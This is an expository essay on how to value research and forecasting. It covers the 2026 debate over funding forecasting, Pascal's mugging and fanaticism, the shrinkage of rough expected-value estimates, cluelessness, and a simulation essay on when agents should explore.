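In 2026, Marcus Abramovitch made a broader complaint in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year and has made tens of thousands of dollars on prediction markets. As he points out, he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

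He estimates that effective altruists have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and says he can't find a case where it led to demonstrably better decisions about something that matters. He contrasts this with hens living outside cages and about 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation. He suspects that forecasting survives because effective altruists and rationalists enjoy it. His total is uncertain. He wrote that the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, had received millions of dollars, which its director denied, while the forum's entry, *Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting*, lists $2 million from one funder as of July 2022. But the sums are clearly large, since the funder Coefficient Giving granted $15.9 million through its Forecasting Fund in 2025. It has since closed the fund.

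There are several possible reasons why nobody can point to decisions that forecasts improved. Perhaps nobody would act differently whatever the forecasts were, in which case funders should stop paying for them. Officials might be willing to act on forecasts but never receive them, in which case the money should go towards delivering them. Or people may have acted on forecasts without anyone being able to show it, in which case forecasters need to keep better records.

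Small gains in forecasting accuracy probably don't change what anyone does. A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, which has funded a lot of forecasting, is a successful forecaster himself, and he wrote that he knew of no important institution that could usefully respond differently to a 63% forecast than to a 65% one. But some forecasts do affect decisions. The economist Eva Vivalt, who works unpaid on a platform that collects predictions of research results, said she would never run an experiment now without using forecasts in her power calculations, which researchers use to decide how many participants they need. Choosing the number of participants is a real decision, although a much smaller one than the funders had in mind.

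In *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, Newport, the Swift Centre's executive director and a former adviser at the UK Treasury, writes that senior officials often don't know which risks they should be looking at, so forecasters give them precise answers to questions the officials never asked. He says that if someone puts a bare percentage in a document for a minister, the minister's office will probably send it back as too technical. He has asked dozens of officials about the large forecasting reports, and most laughed and said they didn't have time to read them. He thinks the benefit of forecasting comes when two colleagues discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart and have to explain why.

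Newport has an interest too, since his organisation sells this kind of help, and he complains that funders turned him down when he wanted to train civil servants. But others with different interests give similar accounts. The Founders Pledge grantmaker interviewed people about a grant for forecasting at a security think tank, and almost all saw good forecasts as a side effect of a process that was useful for finding questions and bringing out disagreements. A former analyst, commenting on *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, said experienced clients don't find the published number very useful and prefer to question the forecaster about her assumptions. If these accounts are right, some of the benefit comes from better reasoning, and a VOI calculation based only on the final probability would leave it out.

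Abramovitch doubts that forecasting only needs better delivery. He compares this idea to a start-up blaming its marketing when its product doesn't sell, and says that very useful things, such as AI chatbots, spread quickly without much promotion. A commenter replied that seatbelts and childproof medicine caps were useful too, but people didn't widely adopt them until someone made a concentrated effort. Useful things can spread either way, so these examples don't settle much. Newport's own account can also support either side, because he says that even effective altruist organisations, which believe in forecasting and don't have to work through a minister's office, struggle to use it in their own decisions.

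Josh Rosenberg, chief executive and co-founder of the Forecasting Research Institute, defended the field. Abramovitch says the institute has received tens of millions of dollars, and Rosenberg declared his interest at the start of his reply. He shares many of the criticisms, but he says the institute has informed AI companies' policies on developing more capable systems and has advised senior US national security officials. He can't publish most of the details, though he has shared case studies with the institute's funders.

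Rosenberg's best public example concerns Coefficient Giving. The institute ran a tournament in which experts and successful forecasters predicted, among other things, how AI would do on standard tests. Participants expected AI to reach the top of most existing tests within a few years. The institute also found that people's disagreements about AI's effects didn't depend on progress on those tests. According to Rosenberg, these findings partly inspired Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better tests. Coefficient Giving's public announcement cites the tournament.

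This is fairly good evidence that a forecast affected a decision. It doesn't show whether Coefficient Giving would have invited the proposals anyway, or whether the new tests led anyone to do something better. The confidential cases are harder to assess, because outsiders can't see whether the advice changed a policy, or in which direction. One commenter, who thinks the best-known forecasters greatly underestimate the risk of human extinction from AI, suggested that the institute's advice may have made companies' policies worse. Rosenberg replied that most of this work concerned the risks of biological and cyber attacks, on which forecasters and experts have largely agreed.

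Rosenberg also argues that the fair comparison is with think tanks and organisations that publish data for everyone, whose benefits are spread widely and hard to measure. That seems right, and it explains why Abramovitch can't find results as visible as cage-free hens. But Rosenberg says most attempts to evaluate think tanks have disappointed him, so the comparison gives funders little reason to think either kind of work is worth its cost.

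If research goes unused mainly because people don't hear about it, funders have probably paid for the wrong improvements. The funder choosing between two charities has a one in ten chance of acting on her study. Making the study perfectly accurate would raise its value from $11,000 to $25,000. Raising the chance that she acts on it to one in two, with no change in accuracy, would raise its value to $55,000.

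Better evidence on uptake wouldn't be very hard to collect. Before seeing a forecast, a decision-maker could write down what she plans to do and what result would change her mind. She could keep the record confidential, and it could still be useful if she released it years later. Vivalt knew of no randomised trial of whether forecasts change decisions, and she is planning one.

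## Can a tiny chance of a huge discovery justify research?

A study that will almost certainly change nothing can still seem worth its cost if the possible discovery is important enough. The earlier examples involved fairly ordinary chances, such as one in four or one in ten. Some arguments for research depend on chances many millions of times smaller, and maximizing expected value with chances that small can lead to choices that most people find absurd.

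The standard illustration is Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff determines the choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced it in a 2007 blog post, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. In Yudkowsky's version, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* summarises, a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you give him five dollars. He is almost certainly lying, but if you give his threat any probability at all, he can name a number of victims large enough to make paying the better choice in expectation.

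Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, gives the mugger more respectable numbers. A descendant of Pascal meets a stranger in a pub who says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The brewery that makes the pub's beer also develops vaccines, but it is £2 short on its electricity bill, so Pascal should buy the stranger a pint. Pascal thinks there is a one in a billion chance that the plague is real and, if it is, a one in a million chance that the pint would stop it. Together that is one in a quadrillion. About ten quadrillion people could live in the future if humanity survives, so by Pascal's own figures the pint saves ten lives in expectation. He objects that humanity will probably die out later anyway, with a probability of 99%. That cuts the benefit to a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days, which is still a lot for a pint. (The mugger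 says 200 days, underselling his own case.)

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) describes a donor who can give $2,000 either to a charity that distributes bed nets, which will certainly prevent one death, or to speculative research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. There is a minuscule chance that her donation to the research would lead to a method for running blissful minds on positronium, and so to arbitrarily many happy lives. However small that chance is, expected value favours the research if the number of lives is large enough.

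### The same multiplication in a VOI estimate

Neither story is strictly a VOI argument, because the pint and the donation would bring about the good outcome directly, not by improving a later choice. But a VOI calculation can also multiply a tiny probability by a huge payoff. Perfect information about charity B was worth $250,000 to the funder with $1 million when B had a one in four chance of doing 20 units of good per dollar. Suppose B instead has a one in a quadrillion chance of doing 2.5 quadrillion units per dollar, and otherwise does 4. Charity A, at 10 units, still looks better, and perfect information is still worth $250,000, because being able to switch to B if it turns out better still adds an expected 2.5 units per dollar.

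The result is stranger if the study is right only 80% of the time. About one time in five, it will report that B works, and practically all of those reports will be false. Yet a positive report raises B's expected value to 14, so the funder moves all her money to B. By this calculation the study is worth $80,000, although its only realistic effect is a 20% chance of sending $1 million to the worse charity.

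Estimates like this can be too high because of the stakes, the probability, or the amount of ignorance they assume.

The stakes have no natural limit when they include everyone who might ever live. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use three figures for the expected number of future beings, ranging from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁴. One of their examples is a search for the remaining large asteroids that might hit Earth, which is a real case of VOI because people would try to deflect an asteroid only if they found one on a collision course. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 spent on the search would save 300,000 lives on the highest figure, 0.3 on the middle one and 0.00003 on the lowest, while $100 spent on bed nets saves 0.025 lives. Whether the search beats bed nets therefore depends on how many people will live in the future, which the search can't determine.

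Very small probabilities are a problem because people can't estimate them. Nobody could tell a one in a quadrillion chance that B works from a one in a quintillion chance, but the lower chance would cut the value of perfect information from $250,000 to $250. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that evidence usually isn't precise enough to determine the probability of very improbable outcomes, and that rounding down to zero is sometimes reasonable. A fixed cut-off is harder to defend, because the result depends on how the risk is described. As *Pascal's mugging* points out, a 1 in 100 risk per century is also a 1 in 5.2 billion risk per minute.

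### Overstated ignorance

Ignorance can inflate an estimate even when the stakes and probabilities look ordinary. Suppose a rival charity is worse than the funder's current choice by m on average, and her uncertainty about the difference follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. With perfect information she would switch only when the rival was really better, and the value of that information is

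s · φ(m/s) − m · Φ(−m/s)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. Here are some values when m is 1:

| s | Chance that the rival is better | Value of perfect information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 5 | 42% | 1.53 |
| 10 | 46% | 3.51 |

Raising s from 1 to 10 multiplies the value of the information by about 42, though nobody has learned anything new about either charity. A funder who sets s at 10 is claiming that the rival could easily be 10 units better than her current choice, and she needs evidence for that as much as for any other claim, even though admitting ignorance usually sounds modest. Askell was right that research tends to be worth more when estimates are less resilient, but this also gives anyone seeking research funding a reason to exaggerate how little people know.

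### Shrinking rough estimates

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that people should correct a rough estimate by combining it with a prior, meaning what they would have expected before seeing the estimate, and that the rougher the estimate, the less it should count.

One of his examples compares a restaurant with 3 reviews averaging 5 stars to another with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. BeerAdvocate, a beer-ranking site, accounts for the number of reviews by in effect giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Under the same rule, the first restaurant would score about 3.97 and the second about 4.70.

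Karnofsky assumed that, for charities, both the prior and the error in the estimate are normally distributed, and he weighted the prior and the estimate by the inverse of their variances. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an act is worth X, where the error in that claim also has a standard deviation of X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01, so the mugger weakens his case by naming more victims.

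That last result depends on the error growing as fast as the claim. If the error stayed at 10 whatever the mugger said, the adjusted value would be about 1% of the claim, and a large enough claim would again justify giving in to him. Assuming that the error grows with the claim seems reasonable for a stranger who invents his numbers, but less so for a scientist whose estimate of the stakes has some independent support.

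Karnofsky's model also corrects overstated ignorance, because in it a new estimate, however rough, always leaves a person less uncertain than her prior did. Suppose the funder already thinks the rival is worse by 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and then sees a back-of-the-envelope calculation with an error of 10. Her standard deviation falls to just under 1, so perfect information is worth about 0.08 to her. She would get 3.51 only if she mistook the calculation's error for her own uncertainty about the rival charity.

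Choosing the prior is difficult. Karnofsky asks whether the prior for a deworming charity should come from the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind, and notes that nobody has these figures. Choosing a prior is even harder for an unprecedented kind of research.

A funder who picks the best of many proposals has another reason to shrink her estimates, the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten studies are each worth exactly 1, and she estimates each with an unbiased error that has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of her ten estimates will average about 2.5, and the highest of a hundred would average about 3.5. She will be disappointed on average even though each estimate was unbiased. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) applies this to donors who compare charities informally, since they also pick the best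 of several uncertain options.

### The case for accepting long shots

Refusing such gambles also creates problems. Greaves and MacAskill describe an argument by Beckstead and Thomas that starts with a certain good outcome, such as saving a thousand lives. You can then make a series of swaps, each of which multiplies the size of the prize by ten and the chance of winning it by 0.99. Each swap looks worthwhile, but after about 2,750 of them the chance of winning is one in a trillion. Anyone with consistent preferences who prefers saving the original thousand lives to taking that last gamble must reject at least one of the swaps, however large the prize is.

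Wilkinson calls accepting these gambles fanaticism, and argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse. For example, a person could avoid it by capping how much value the world can contain. The value of saving a life would then depend on how close the world already is to the cap, and therefore on how many good lives there were in ancient Egypt. A funder with such a cap might have reason to pay for archaeology before choosing between bed nets and positronium. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends this argument against more recent objections.

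Another problem he lists is that people who reject fanaticism often have to leave options unranked, or rank them differently, even when they already know how they would rank them if they learned more. That is awkward for anyone who cares about VOI, because you shouldn't need to gather information when you already know what it would lead you to choose.

These are strong arguments about what to do with a tiny probability once you have one. But they don't help a funder estimate that probability, and the estimate is the weakest part of most speculative research proposals.

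Small probabilities can still be worth acting on, though. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Lewis (2022) points out that people routinely guard against risks of one in a million. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and such a failure hardly ever causes a fatal crash, but pilots still train for it and nobody calls this Pascal's mugging. He suggests that chances of at least one in a million shouldn't be considered Pascalian. The philosopher Richard Chappell commented that even a one in a trillion chance can be fine if good evidence supports it, as it might for an asteroid survey. The probabilities to distrust are the ones that people more or less make up. Another commenter gave the example of spending a year on AI safety, where the estimate might multiply five guesses, each uncertain by a factor of ten.

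Eva Vivalt and Marcus Abramovitch had a similar exchange in 2026 during the dispute over forecasting. Vivalt suggested estimating forecasting's impact by looking at large organisations interested in it, which together spend over $100 billion a year. She asked whether forecasts inform perhaps 1% of an organisation's funding, and how much difference they make there. Abramovitch replied that he distrusts any argument that multiplies a small chance by a big number, because people are very bad at estimating small percentages. Vivalt said she shared his distrust, but that her 1% was a share of spending, not a probability.

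The difference matters because an organisation could check what share of its spending uses forecasts by listing the relevant programmes and adding up their budgets. If they came to 1% of $100 billion, forecasts would inform $1 billion of spending, and making that money 1% more effective would be worth $10 million a year. The improvement would still be hard to measure, but that is a much easier question than whether an outcome has a one in a quadrillion chance of happening.

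### If you don't know what helps, should you fund research?

Sometimes the problem is that nobody knows whether an act would do good or harm, rather than the size of the probability. A commenter on Lewis's post imagined a country that will be either saved or destroyed, with equal chances, if everyone stamps their left foot. There is no reason to stamp, but there could be a very good reason to find out which outcome would follow. This suggests that people who can't tell what would improve the far future could fall back on funding research until they can.

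Greaves and MacAskill give a careful version of the argument. They suppose that no direct attempt to improve the far future currently looks better than the best ways of helping people soon, but that enough further information would very probably reveal one that does. Society could then do more good by funding the research, "provided that subsequent governments or philanthropists would take due note of the results". The argument therefore depends on research being able to find the answer and on later funders or governments using it. Either condition could fail, and people who repeat the argument as "at least fund research" leave both out.

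Anthony DiGiovanni rejects the fallback for a deeper reason. In *Cluelessness* (2026), he argues that people understand the total consequences of their acts too coarsely to say which of two acts is better for everyone over the whole future. He represents this with imprecise probabilities, which give each act a range of expected values instead of one number, and the ranges for any two acts overlap too much to rank them. The argument applies to research too, because research is also an act. In a passage that *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* quotes, he imagines someone who spends free time studying which interventions are robust instead of reflecting on virtue ethics. This might change which strategies come to mind later and lead that person to attempt something worse than they otherwise would have.

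Good's theorem doesn't answer this objection, because it assumes that information is free and that gathering it changes nothing else. DiGiovanni claims only that nobody can say whether research does harm on balance. Examples like his could be made up about any activity, and for most activities people would reply that such side effects are as likely to help as to harm. DiGiovanni thinks nobody has evidence for that balance. Balfour's mugger makes the same point when Pascal suggests that the risks of his everyday choices cancel out.

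### How evidence can widen a range

Imprecise probabilities also allow dilation, in which new evidence makes a range wider. Suppose you toss a fair coin without seeing how it lands, and your probability for some unrelated claim ranges from 10% to 90%. Someone who knows whether the claim is true looks at the coin and tells you only whether the two match, meaning heads and true, or tails and false. If they match, the coin is heads exactly when the claim is true, so your probability of heads goes from 50% to a range of 10% to 90%. If they don't match, you get the same range. You know before you ask that either answer will leave you more uncertain about the coin.

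This can make free information worth avoiding. Suppose you can choose between $40 and a bet that pays $100 if the coin is heads, and you judge each option by its lowest expected value. Before you hear the answer, the bet is worth $50, so you would take it. After you hear it, the bet's lowest expected value is $10, so you would take the $40. Beforehand, you should therefore be willing to pay up to $10 not to hear the answer. As the first section explained, the problem disappears if you are free to ignore what you learn. Dilation removes the guarantee that free information can't hurt, but gives little reason to expect research to usually backfire.

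### The Learning Trap

In 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum held a Cluelessness Critiques Week, with a competition for essays challenging DiGiovanni's argument. A July entry, *The Learning Trap*, tests simulated agents. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic AI model, wrote the essay and the code, and the person who submitted the essay chose the line of argument and reproduced the results.

In the main simulation, each agent has 500 turns. On each turn, it can try one of ten projects, about half of which do harm, or take a safe option worth zero. Trying a project gives a noisy signal of its value. One agent has precise probabilities and learns in the standard way. Two others have the same wide ranges of probabilities but act differently when they can't rank the options. One of these sticks with the safe option unless a project looks better even in the worst case, and the other picks at random from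 the options that no other option clearly beats.

Over 300 runs, the precise agent earned about 661 on average and the random picker about 670, a difference well within what chance could produce. The cautious agent earned zero. Its wide ranges kept it from trying anything, so they never narrowed. The random picker began with eleven options it couldn't rank, including the safe one, and ended with only one.

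The cautious agent's rule guarantees its failure, so running it 300 times adds no evidence. The random picker's success is more informative because it shows that an agent can respect its own imprecision and still learn. But it learned because every project gave it evidence about the outcome it cared about. In a second simulation, where agents made a single choice and never saw the result, an agent acting on its best guess did no better than a coin flip. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about cases like this.

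Its third model concerns exploration. A familiar activity yields 1 per turn. An unfamiliar one yields 2 per turn if it is favourable. If it is harmful, the agent loses 50 once and also loses a turn. Over T turns, exploring is better if the chance that the unfamiliar activity is favourable exceeds 51/(T + 51). That threshold is 84% for 10 turns but only 9% for 500. So an agent with 500 turns should explore even if it can only put the chance between 15% and 90%.

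DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction. He thinks that impartial concern for consequences favours no option, including doing nothing, and that people can choose on other grounds. He also said that learning some new considerations isn't enough, since people would need to learn every consideration that could reverse their conclusion. Finally, nobody knows T, the number of turns the agent has. This seriously weakens the third model, because with a 15% chance of a favourable result, exploring is worthwhile only if the agent has more than 289 turns, or more than 2,800 if the possible harm is 500 instead of 50.

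The entrant accepted the point about inaction but thought that what people learn by acting still favours action. He saw the remaining disagreement as an empirical one about how clueless people are and how hard it is to become less clueless. He said he would take DiGiovanni's argument more seriously if people's short- and medium-term predictions turned out to be poor, and asked what evidence would make DiGiovanni take it less seriously.

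Other entries challenged different steps. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* holds that people may be able to tell indirectly what a better-informed version of themselves would prefer, without working out all the consequences. *A case for ignoring unawareness* defends relying on simpler and more robust arguments when the full consequences can't be worked out. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* asks why learning, which helps people pursue almost every other goal, should be so much less reliable for impartial altruists. DiGiovanni answers that impartial altruists understand much less about what determines the outcome, and have more often discovered something that turned an apparent benefit into a harm.

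That answer is much more convincing for some kinds of research than for others. A trial of a malaria programme can show within a few years whether fewer children died, and a funder can use the result to decide on her next grant. The trial can't show how those children's survival will affect the world in a thousand years. A funder who cares about both has good reason to pay for the trial for the children's sake, but she can't assume it will also show whether the grant was good for the far future.
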